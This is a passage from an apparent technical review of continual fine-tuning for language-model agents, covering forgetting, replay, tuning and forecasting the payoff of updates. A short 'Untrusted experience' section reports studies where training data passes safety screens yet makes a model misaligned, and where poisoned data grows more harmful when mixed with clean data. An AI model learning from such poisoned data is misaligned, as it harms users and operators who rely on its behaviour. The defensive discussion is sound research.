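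So the advantage shouldn't come from reinforcement learning itself, and two experiments support this. In the image classifier, the researchers could work out which correct labels required the smallest change, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other experiment, a method that trained only on correct answers the model had just generated, without penalising failures, retained old abilities about as well as GRPO.

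Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same difference with larger models. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion on three tasks each. In these six comparisons, supervised training on another model's answers lowered average accuracy on other tasks by between 5.6 and 38.5 points. The largest drop with GRPO was 3.4 points. They also dispute part of the explanation, because the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that divergence doesn't fully predict the damage. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

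Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the model still forgot a lot when they fine-tuned it on correct answers collected from it once, before training, but forgot little or nothing when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. An operator who fine-tunes an agent on a month of its saved successful attempts is also collecting the data only once. Collecting new data would require the agent to attempt the tasks again partway through training, and many real tasks happen only once.

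### A challenge from better tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen settings. They repeated an earlier experiment in which supervised training on tool use had damaged Qwen2.5-7B. With a lower learning rate and fewer examples per training step, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on its earlier abilities. They also revisited the case where Chen, Razin and colleagues had found the most forgetting, and supervised training with different settings matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

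They then chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in nine earlier abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The comparison method was self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy form of distillation in which the teacher is given a demonstration as extra text.

| New task | Method | Gain (points) | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
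| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised training and SDFT do about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. If the operator accepts a loss of at most 3 points elsewhere, supervised training gains only 7.3 points on the exam, while SDFT gains 18.5. Good settings can therefore prevent most of the forgetting on some tasks, but not all.

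This weakens any estimate of harm that comes from a single setting, but it doesn't fully answer Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already tried many settings for supervised training and still found that it forgot more. They used a smaller model, and Joshi and colleagues mostly compared supervised training with SDFT, not with reinforcement learning. An operator who picks settings only by results on the new task can do a lot of unnecessary damage. On chemistry, doing so with supervised training gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1 elsewhere.

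Reinforcement learning isn't always safe either. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on robot control, cites a case where removing a penalty for moving away from the original model led to collapse after early progress. But *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), also on robots, found that a large pretrained model forgot little when it learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. Switching to supervised training caused large losses.

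### Two different questions about on-policy data

The web-search study by Chen, Yang and colleagues favours training on the teacher's attempts, while *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues) favour training on the model's own attempts. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Those two papers tested whether training a model on one task made it worse at others. The web-search study tested whether an agent kept improving at web searches over three rounds of training on them. That agent may have forgotten how to write code without any effect on the study's results.

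The term "off-policy" also covers very different kinds of data. *Retaining by Doing* used answers from a model with 70 billion parameters. If the main text of the web-search paper describes the teacher correctly, that paper's off-policy data came from the student's own model with some lessons added. This data would be much closer to what the student already does, so under the KL explanation, training on it should do less damage.

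*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares two ways for a student model to learn from a teacher, which is the same model given extra information. Learning from the teacher on the student's own attempts gave better results on a programming benchmark, and less forgetting on other tasks, than fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers. The comparison covered a single course of training, so it doesn't show what happens over many rounds.

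For one round, the evidence favours on-policy data for protecting unrelated abilities. It can't stop an agent from learning a bad habit, as when self-distillation lowered the AppWorld score of Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent by almost 13 points. Over several rounds, the teacher may find little to correct in a poor attempt by the student, and the student may learn more from a complete successful attempt. To guard against both bad habits and damage to unrelated abilities, an operator has to test the agent on its job and on some unrelated tasks after every round.

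### SEAL and repeated self-edits

An early demonstration of the problem came from SEAL, a system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) that lets a language model write its own training data. The model reads a passage, writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage, and then trains on it. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to better answers after training, when the passage is no longer in the context.

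SEAL's self-edits worked well for single passages. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of questions correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on SEAL's self-edit. But when the model trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though it didn't collapse. SEAL had no safeguard against forgetting, so a similar system with one might forget less.

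Later work added safeguards against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) kept SEAL's self-edits and added a gate that tests each one for forgetting, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down. In *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model trains on outputs from its own earlier versions and retains nearly as much as it would with reinforcement learning, without needing a way to score answers. SDFT (2026) also uses the model's own outputs. These results suggest that SEAL's decline came partly from its method, though none of the later methods eliminates forgetting.

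### What the remedies cost

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls replay, or access to past data during training, the most reliable protection currently available against forgetting. The amount needed can be small. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model that learned a series of tasks without replay lost an average of 13.93 points on the earlier ones. When it replayed its own answers to earlier tasks, it lost 2.29 points with a replay budget of 1% and 0.65 points with a budget of 10%. Across three models, replaying the model's own answers cut forgetting by 42% to 46% compared with ordinary replay.

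An operator often doesn't have the data that gave a model its original abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having the model write its own replay text before it learns anything new. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but new information still overwrote old in models that were close to capacity. Replay also protects only what it includes, and CLaaS's replay buffer held only a few minutes of experience. An ability that rarely appears in the model's own text could probably be lost too.

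Separate adapters prevent interference between jobs, as they did with PEAM's crafting and combat skills. However, the system must choose the right adapter for each task, and a lesson stored in one adapter can't help with a task that uses another. Two lessons in the same adapter can still interfere. A single adapter still offers some protection because it restricts how the weights can change. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* reports that using adapters avoided much of the loss seen when training all the weights of robots' models.

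Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs many more training steps, and that replay makes faster training safe. Joshi and colleagues didn't establish why small steps work. They probably help because the training method recalculates the gradient after each one and can find a solution closer to the starting point. If one large step were simply split into ten small ones in the same direction, the weights would end up in the same place.

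Finding a safe learning rate also takes work. Joshi and colleagues' full search covered 21 settings per task. A shortcut needed only four, by starting with few examples per step and lowering the learning rate whenever scores on other tasks fell by more than 2 points. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best result on the bar exam. Four trial runs may be acceptable for an operator who trains once a month, but they would quadruple the amount of training for one who trains after every task, unless the same setting stayed safe for a long time.

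An operator can undo a harmful update by rolling back to the previous weights, which is easy with an adapter, but only after someone notices the damage. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished harmful settings from safe ones. Stopping early didn't help either, because severe forgetting began early in training. The operator therefore has to test the model on other tasks to detect the damage.

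That test can cover just a few abilities. Most of the nine abilities rose and fell together, so Joshi and colleagues tried using only three: general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. On both tasks they had held back, those three led to the same choice of settings as all nine. The test should make the model write out answers, since multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable while coding, mathematics and instruction following got much worse.

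A large loss is also easier to detect than a small gain. Suppose that, on 200 test tasks, a new model fails 30 that the old one solved and solves 12 that the old one failed, a net loss of 9 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a loss at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Rollback therefore protects well against a sudden large loss, but poorly against a loss of half a point per update, and it can't help with an ability that nobody tested.

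### Do larger batches help?

Gathering more experience before each update should reduce the first kind of harm, learning accidents, because an accident makes up a smaller share of a month's data than of a day's. It also reduces interference among the new tasks. Suppose a single weight $x$ affects two tasks with losses $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$. If the agent trains fully on the first task and then the second, it ends at $x = -1$ with losses of 4 and 0. If it trains on both together, it ends at $x = 0$ with a loss of 1 on each, which halves the total.

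Updates can still interfere with each other when tasks are mixed in one run. SEAL's accuracy was 47.0% when it trained on single passages and 43.8% when it trained on 200 together. *Self-Adapting Language Models* attributes the drop to likely interference between gradients. With training text written by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 46.3% for single passages to 39.4% for 200, but with text from the small model before its reinforcement learning, it rose slightly, from 39.7% to 41.0%. The larger run also used five pieces of training text for each passage, so these figures only roughly measure the damage.

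For abilities outside the batch, waiting may only postpone the harm, because the damage may depend on how much new material the model absorbs rather than on the number of updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points to a limit on this amount. It wrote four sets of 500 facts, one after another, into a deliberately restricted part of a model. Each update stored about 82.5% as much as the one before, a rate at which 90% of the total capacity would be gone after twelve updates. After the fourth update, the model had kept only 31% of its recall of the first set. Most models have more room than this restricted part, but Marek and colleagues found the same conflict between storing new material and keeping old material in ordinary models that were nearly full.

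Large batches also failed to prevent the decline over repeated rounds. Chen, Yang and colleagues drew on a set of 15,000 questions, far more than most agents would see in a month, but their agent still fell below its original accuracy when the teacher had the same lessons throughout. How the system turned experience into training data mattered more than how much experience it had. The longer an operator trains on attempts from the old weights, the less those attempts resemble what the updated model would produce.

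The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the main danger is learning accidental patterns than when it is losing old abilities. An operator worried about damaging the agent's date handling would do better to add replay to today's update than to wait a month and train without it.

### Untrusted experience

Waiting also gives people time to review the data, which matters when some of it comes from strangers who may want to change the agent's behaviour. But review can miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that harmful data with little effect on its own can become more harmful when clean data is added. An operator therefore can't assume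 that a record is safe because it looks harmless, or that a large batch will dilute a bad one. Testing the trained model as well as the data would catch some of these cases, but it could miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. The safest course is to keep experience from unknown users out of training, though the agent would then learn less from them.

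## Can the payoff of an update be predicted?

The four views also differ on whether an operator can predict which updates will be worthwhile. An operator with a good forecast could train only at the right moments. Fixed rounds, frequent small updates and text memory alone don't require a forecast, so they make more sense when a good one isn't available. The most developed forecasting methods come from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Researchers have also tried to predict what fine-tuning will do for a language model, though usually for a single training run on a fixed benchmark.

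### Updates as investments

In *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015) treat an update as an investment that an operator should make only if they expect a sufficient return. In one of their examples, sensors in a chemical plant send readings every second, but changes that require a new model happen about once a year. A model that updated with every reading would update about 30 million times between those changes.

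To measure the gain from an update, they keep the old model running beside the new one until the next update. If $\lambda_t(M)$ is the loss of model $M$ on prediction $t$, the gain from the $k$th update is

$$\gamma_k = \sum_t \big[\lambda_t(M_{k-1}) - \lambda_t(M_k)\big],$$

where the sum covers every prediction until the next update. Both models face the same questions, so a week of hard ones doesn't count against the update. The return on investment is this gain divided by the cost, which includes computation, late predictions, obtaining correct answers and moving data. An operator also pays to keep the option of updating open, for instance by storing data, even when no update follows.

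One test used eight months of hourly data from a chemical reactor, where a model estimated how active a catalyst still was. Updating the model after every reading gave the lowest error, but updating it every 54 readings (just over two days) gave the best return.

The update with the highest return isn't always the best choice, because return is the ratio of successes gained to successes lost. An update that loses 1 success and gains 5 has a return of 5, while one that loses 10 and gains 30 has a return of only 3. But the second leaves the operator 20 successes better off, compared with 4 for the first. The ratio helps when dividing a limited budget among several projects, but for a single agent it's safer to subtract the losses from the gains.

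In the reactor study, running the old model alongside the updated one took very little computation. But a language-model agent would have to do each task twice, once with each version, in separate copies of the repository so that one version's changes don't affect the other. Measuring small gains would also take many tasks. If the two versions get different results on 13% of tasks, it takes about 570 tasks for a gain of 3 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

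Even an accurate measurement of payoff describes an update that has already happened. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest watching the trend in returns, and updating less often or stopping when they stay low. Their reactor model, updated every 110 readings, had two separate periods of low returns. Returns recovered after the first, so an operator who had stopped updating for good then would have missed later gains.

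### Estimating today's loss

The threshold rule of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, which they call CARA (cost-aware retraining algorithm), uses an estimate of the present staleness cost instead of past returns. It estimates the loss on a new question $q$ from the model's errors on recent examples that resemble it:

$$\psi(q, D, M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(M,x,y).$$

Here $D$ is the set of recent examples, $\ell$ is the model's loss on an example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is higher the more closely the example resembles the question.

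Suppose a coding agent has two recent examples, a database bug and a date bug, and its next task has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The estimated loss on that task is 0.9/2, or 0.45, if the agent failed only the database bug, and 0.1/2, or 0.05, if it failed only the date bug. Summing these estimates over all current questions gives the function $\Psi$ in the staleness cost described earlier.

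CARA sets the threshold using past periods. For each period, it records the staleness cost of keeping each older model and the cost of training a new one. It then searches for the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost.

Regol and colleagues object that CARA needs some of the new training data before it can decide, and that its threshold stays fixed as new evidence arrives. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much time is left in the job. CARA would start an update as readily on the last day as on the first, even though a last-day update would have almost no time to produce enough benefit to justify it.

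### Forecasting a table of errors

Regol and colleagues take the horizon into account with their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF). It uses a table in which the entry $e_{i,j}$ is the error rate, in period $j$, of the model trained in period $i$. Past results fill part of the table, and UPF forecasts the rest, including the error rates of models not yet trained.

Here is an invented example for a coding agent with three periods left, each with 100 tasks. The entries are forecast failures.

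| Latest update | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before period 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Start of period 1 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| Start of period 2 | – | 16 | 20 |
| Start of period 3 | – | – | 15 |

The objective adds the cost of updates to the errors. If $R$ is the number of updates and $r(t)$ is the period of the latest update by time $t$, the operator wants to minimise

$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{r(t),t}.$$

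As before, $\alpha$ is the cost of an update as a share of one period's predictions. If a period has 100 predictions and an update costs 10 successes, $\alpha$ is 0.1. The eight possible schedules have these total costs, in successes.

| Update at the start of | Failures | Cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No period | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Period 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Period 2 | 56 | 10 | 66 |
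| Period 3 | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Periods 1 and 2 | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Periods 1 and 3 | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Periods 2 and 3 | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| All three | 49 | 30 | 79 |

Waiting one period before updating is better than updating now, and updating now is better than never updating. If an update meant giving up between 2 and 5 successes, the operator should train in both period 2 and period 3. If it meant giving up more than 34, the operator should not train at all.

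UPF forecasts the missing entries by linear regression. The regression uses the periods in which the model was trained and tested, the gap between them, and how far the average input moved between the two latest periods. In the main experiments, UPF started with only 21 known entries from seven past periods. It refits the regression whenever new results arrive.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong, so UPF expresses each one as a probability distribution instead of a single value. It adds these up into two distributions of total cost, one for retraining now and one for keeping the current model, assuming later decisions follow the same rule. It then compares their 95th percentiles, the totals each option should exceed only 5% of the time, and retrains if the one for retraining is lower.

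This comparison favours the safer option. Suppose updating is forecast to lose 72 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and keeping the model is forecast to lose 76, with a standard deviation of 2. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the 95th percentiles are about 85 and 79, so under this rule the agent keeps the model, even though updating would lose fewer successes on average. That caution would suit an agent, because an update can go badly wrong.

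But UPF's forecaster can't represent this difference well, because it treats the entries as independent and gives them all the same variance. Both totals add up the same number of entries, so they also have the same variance, and only the shapes of their distributions can separate the two percentiles. In tests on six datasets, using the 95th percentile instead of the median lowered the cost on five, by at most about 4%.

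### Can training ever pay?

An operator can sometimes rule out training without a forecast. If training one period later can change the error rate by at most $L$, the limit given earlier on the number of updates is $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$. Regol and colleagues derive it by showing that adding one more update to a schedule that has $r$ can save at most $L(T-r)^2$. But their argument actually gives $T + 1 - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$, one more than they print. If updates cost almost nothing and every one helped, the best plan would be to train in all $T$ periods, which the printed limit wrongly rules out. Their advice never to train when the printed limit is below 1 still holds when there are three or more periods.

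A short calculation gives a tighter limit than the printed one. An update in period $t$ replaces a model that is at most $t$ periods older, and it can help only in the $T - t + 1$ periods that remain, so it saves at most $L\,t\,(T - t + 1)$. Suppose an agent will work for 12 months at 400 tasks a month, and $L$ is 0.01. This limit peaks in the sixth and seventh months, at 0.42 of a month's tasks, or 168 successes. If an update costs more than 168 successes are worth, the operator shouldn't train at all. The printed limit would rule out training only above 484 successes.

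$L$ is the hard part for an agent because a single update can teach a language model an essential setting or damage its habits, while a classifier may change little from one month to the next. If $L$ is 0.13, about the drop that self-distillation caused on AppWorld, the limit in this example rises from 168 to about 2,180 successes, which would rule out very few updates.

### UPF's results

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two synthetic datasets, with eight periods in each run. They varied $\alpha$ from zero up to the point where the best choice, even with perfect foresight, would be not to retrain, and measured the area under the total cost curve. Lower values are better, and the figures are comparable only within a column.

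| Method | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.58 | 2.29 | 3.05 |
| CARA, threshold on present staleness | 2.72 | 2.28 | 3.95 |
| Best drift detector | 2.81 | 2.64 | 3.74 |
| Perfect foresight | 2.42 | 2.23 | 2.50 |

On electricity prices, UPF closed almost half of the gap between CARA and perfect foresight. UPF had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, where CARA was slightly better, though UPF and CARA were practically equal on one set of online reviews. UPF's advantage was largest on the wildlife dataset, but that result comes from only three trials.

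UPF did worst where retraining was most attractive. On the electricity data with $\alpha = 0.1$, it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached an average accuracy of 75%, while the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. CARA retrained even less, 0.33 times on average, and reached 66%.

When $\alpha$ was 0.9, UPF hardly ever retrained, and its cost of 2.69 was close to the best possible 2.68. CARA's cost was 2.78, but neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so their costs should have been the same on the same data. The 2.78 and 2.68 therefore seem to come from different runs, and the difference between them is as large as UPF's lead over CARA.

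Predicting how often to retrain also seems easier than predicting when. On a dataset of video game reviews where retraining took few resources, UPF retrained about the right number of times but at the wrong moments, and did worse than methods that retrained more often.

The decisions didn't depend on very accurate forecasts. Replacing the regression on electricity prices with an overfitted one trained on noisy data raised UPF's cost from 2.59 to 2.64, still below CARA's 2.72. When a model ages steadily, a rough estimate of how fast it ages may be enough to decide when to update it.

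### What an agent adds

For a language-model agent, filling in even the known part of the table is a large job. If each of the 21 entries required 200 test tasks, the operator would need 4,200 runs. An agent that handles 20 tasks a day would take 210 days to handle that many. The operator would also have to train the older models.

Interference makes the table itself inadequate. The table identifies a model by the date of its latest update, which works if each new model is trained from scratch on all the data. But an agent's operator usually trains the current weights further, so earlier updates still matter. In the three-period example, an agent updated in period 3 could have had no earlier update, one in period 1, one in period 2, or both. These four agents might have quite different error rates, but they share one row. Over twelve periods, the last row would cover 2,048 update histories.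 The table also measures only the agent's current work, so it leaves out damage to abilities that this work doesn't use.

An agent's experience also depends on its own actions. An operator can test a new classifier on last month's stored data, because the correct answers don't depend on the model. But a log of a coding session records only what happened after the commands that one agent chose. To find out how another version would have done, the operator has to run it in a copy of the original environment. Each update also changes the data the agent will later train on.

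An agent that keeps its current weights can still improve as it collects notes in text memory. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, a forecast that ignored text memory would have put the value of training at almost four times its actual value.

Lu and Kankanhalli's controller, described earlier, learns from an agent's own training decisions. But its reward depends on how much individual answers improve, not on the total effect over the agent's remaining work.

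### Predicting fine-tuning against examples in context

*COSMOS* (Wang, Albarghouthi and Sala, 2025) treats text as an alternative to training. It predicts the accuracy and cost of adapting a language model either by fine-tuning an adapter or by putting similar solved examples in the context.

COSMOS predicts the result of fine-tuning an adapter by training a single linear layer instead, which takes far less computation. The language model stays fixed and turns each training example into a vector, which the layer takes as input. If the layer's accuracy is $p$, COSMOS predicts $ap + b$ for the fine-tuned model, where $a$ and $b$ come from a small validation set.

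For examples in context, COSMOS tests a few small numbers of examples and extends the curve

$$\hat p(d) = p_0 + A(1 - e^{-Bd}),$$

where $d$ is the number of examples, $p_0$ is the accuracy without any, $A$ is the largest possible gain and $B$ sets how quickly it arrives. Suppose $p_0$ is 60%, $A$ is 20 points and $B$ is 0.5. The predicted accuracy is then 72.6% with two examples, 79.6% with eight and 80.0% with sixteen, so the last eight examples add almost nothing.

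Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and finance. They considered 50 fine-tuning set-ups, which differed in the amount of data and training, and five options that differed in the number of examples. They sorted all of these into three cost bands. Within a band, the option COSMOS chose was on average 1.09 points less accurate than the best one. The largest gap was about 5 points, on a common-sense benchmark with a low budget.

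COSMOS used 92.7% less compute than trying every option, but few operators would do that, and one who would otherwise test only three or four would save much less. Its predictions were also off by 1.09 points on average, which is large compared with the 2.2 points that training added to the best text memory in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, so COSMOS is more useful for spotting large differences between options than small ones.

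Its test results somewhat support waiting. With little data or training, fine-tuned models varied a lot in accuracy, and examples in context were more reliable. Fine-tuning usually did better with medium and large budgets. But the tests used question-answering tasks with correct answers already available, not agents at work, and the predictions didn't cover whether fine-tuning would harm the model's other abilities.

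### How much trial training is worth buying?

An operator can also begin the training and predict the final result from the early steps. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) examines how long such a trial should last.

Their starting point is that fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give different results, because chance affects such things as the order of the examples. Let $F$ be the final score and $I_c$ everything the operator knows after $c$ trial steps. With the best possible prediction, the expected squared error is

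$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid I_c)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid I_\infty)] + V(c).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the whole run, such as noise in the final test. The second, $V(c)$, is the extra uncertainty from having seen only the first $c$ steps, and it is the only part that a longer trial can reduce. They model it as $Kc^{-a}$, where $K$ sets its size and $a$ sets how fast it falls. If each step costs $p$ in the same units, the operator should minimise $Kc^{-a} + pc$, which gives

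$$c^* = \left(\frac{aK}{p}\right)^{1/(a+1)}.$$

When $a$ is 1, this is $\sqrt{K/p}$, a square-root rule like the one for the best fixed interval between updates. If $K$ is 400 squared percentage points and $p$ is 0.04, the best trial has 100 steps and leaves a reducible uncertainty of about 2 points. If $a$ is 0.5 instead, the best trial has about 290 steps and leaves almost 5 points.

Luo and colleagues divide tasks into three groups. For sentiment classification, the model and data largely determine the result, so a trial adds little. For school mathematics problems, the outcome is predictable in principle, but the useful evidence comes late, so the trial has to be longer. In the third group, answers or scores are very noisy, and even a long trial leaves the prediction uncertain.

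They used models with up to 8 billion parameters and checked how quickly a trial could place a task in the right group.

| Trial steps | Agreement with the full analysis (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 78 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 90 | 1.71 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps raised the cost by 71% without improving the classification. But the full analysis used 1,500 training runs for each task at each trial length, far more than an operator would do for one update. It also used the variation in results between runs as a stand-in for the error of actual predictions. An operator would have to borrow $K$ and $a$ from similar tasks and hope they still apply.

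The formula also measures the loss from prediction error, but an operator needs to know whether a trial could change the decision about whether to update. Suppose the forecast net benefit of an update is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 successes and a standard deviation of 10. The operator should almost certainly update, so a trial is worth practically nothing. If the mean is 2 successes with the same standard deviation, the update could easily be a mistake. Even then, a perfect prediction would be worth only about 3 successes, so a trial isn't worth running if it would sacrifice more than that.

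### Learning curves in context and in weights

In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) compare context and weights by how much each improves a model's predictions. If a model gives probability $p$ to the correct outcome, the code length is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Raising that probability from 25% to 50% saves one bit.

For either kind of memory, they prove that

$$\text{expected bits saved} = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}_0 - \text{decoding loss}.$$

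$I(Q;Z)$ is the information the memory $Z$ holds about the question $Q$. $\mathrm{KL}_0$ is the most the model can gain by correcting its general expectations, such as the form answers take. The decoding loss is what the model loses by using its memory imperfectly.

It follows that if all the experience fits in the context and stays available there, training on the same experience can add at most the decoding loss. The weights then hold nothing from the experience that the context lacks, so they can help only if the model uses the same information better from the weights than from the context. This may partly explain why training added so little to good text memory in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments. But the limit doesn't strictly apply to those experiments, because GRPO training also used attempts that weren't in the context.

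An operator can find out which memory is currently better by comparing their learning curves, which show the average code length after different amounts of experience. Chlon and Huang show that the prequential score on each item is an unbiased estimate of the curve at that point. Because learning curves can cross, the operator should compare them at the agent's current amount of experience. A total over the whole stream could make text look better because of an early lead that it has since lost.

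They observed such a crossing in a very small transformer solving regression problems. When its context could hold only the last 8 examples, learning from context worked better at first, but fine-tuning had overtaken it by the 128th example. With room for 16, fine-tuning was ahead by the 256th. When all the examples fitted in the context, no fine-tuning schedule they tried improved the model.

A second example is predicting air pressure on aircraft wings. A system that compared each new wing with designs in its context improved from 4.96 bits per value with 4 designs to 3.30 with 512. A separately trained network overtook it between 32 and 128 designs, while the context system was still improving. An operator therefore can't assume that text remains the better choice just because adding more of it still helps.

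These curves assume that the order of the items carries no information. An agent's tasks often change over time, so its curve may get worse because the work has become harder. The operator also can measure the curve for the weights only by making the updates. The curves can show that training has overtaken text, but predicting when it will do so requires extrapolating them.

### A test that can stop at any time

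Once a trained model exists, the operator has to decide whether it beats the agent with text memory. Checking an ordinary statistical test after every task and stopping as soon as it looks significant produces too many false positives. Chlon and Huang use a test based on a series of bets, which can be checked after every task without this problem.

Let $\Delta_j$ be the number of bits by which the context model beats the trained model on question $j$, and let $-b$ be the lowest possible value of $\Delta_j$. Starting with a stake of 1, the test calculates

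$$E_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1 + w_j\frac{\Delta_j}{b}\right),$$

where $w_j$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier results. If the trained model is at least as good, the bets can't make money on average, and the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5%. When it does reach 40, the operator can stop and declare context the winner. A second test with the models exchanged looks for a win by the trained model.

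Suppose $b$ is 10 bits and the bet is 0.5. Each question on which the context model does 2 bits better multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each on which it does 2 bits worse multiplies it by 0.9. Winning 39 such questions in a row would take the stake past 40.

In simulations where neither option was better, the tests gave a false winner in at most 3.3% of cases, within their 5% limit. When one option had a true advantage of 0.5 bits per question, the tests needed a median of 127 questions to detect it. The tests were also used to compare context with fine-tuning on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in 64,000 streams of questions. The results favored the better memory in 61,948 streams and the worse one in 4, and were inconclusive in the rest.

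A shorter code length doesn't always mean more correct answers. On one dataset of speech sounds, the test ranked TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows in its context, above a set of trained decision trees, although the trees labelled slightly more sounds correctly. An agent's operator could instead bet on task success, with $\Delta_j$ equal to 1 if only the first version succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

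Small gains would still take a long time to confirm. If, in every 200 tasks, a new version solves 16 that the old one fails and fails 10 that the old one solves, the stake would typically need about 1,050 tasks to reach 40, even with well-chosen bets. If the new version instead solves only 12 that the old one fails and fails 30 that the old one solves, it would typically take about 185 tasks. The test would therefore be better at stopping a damaging update early than at confirming a small improvement. The operator can run it only after training the new version, when the resources for training have already been used.
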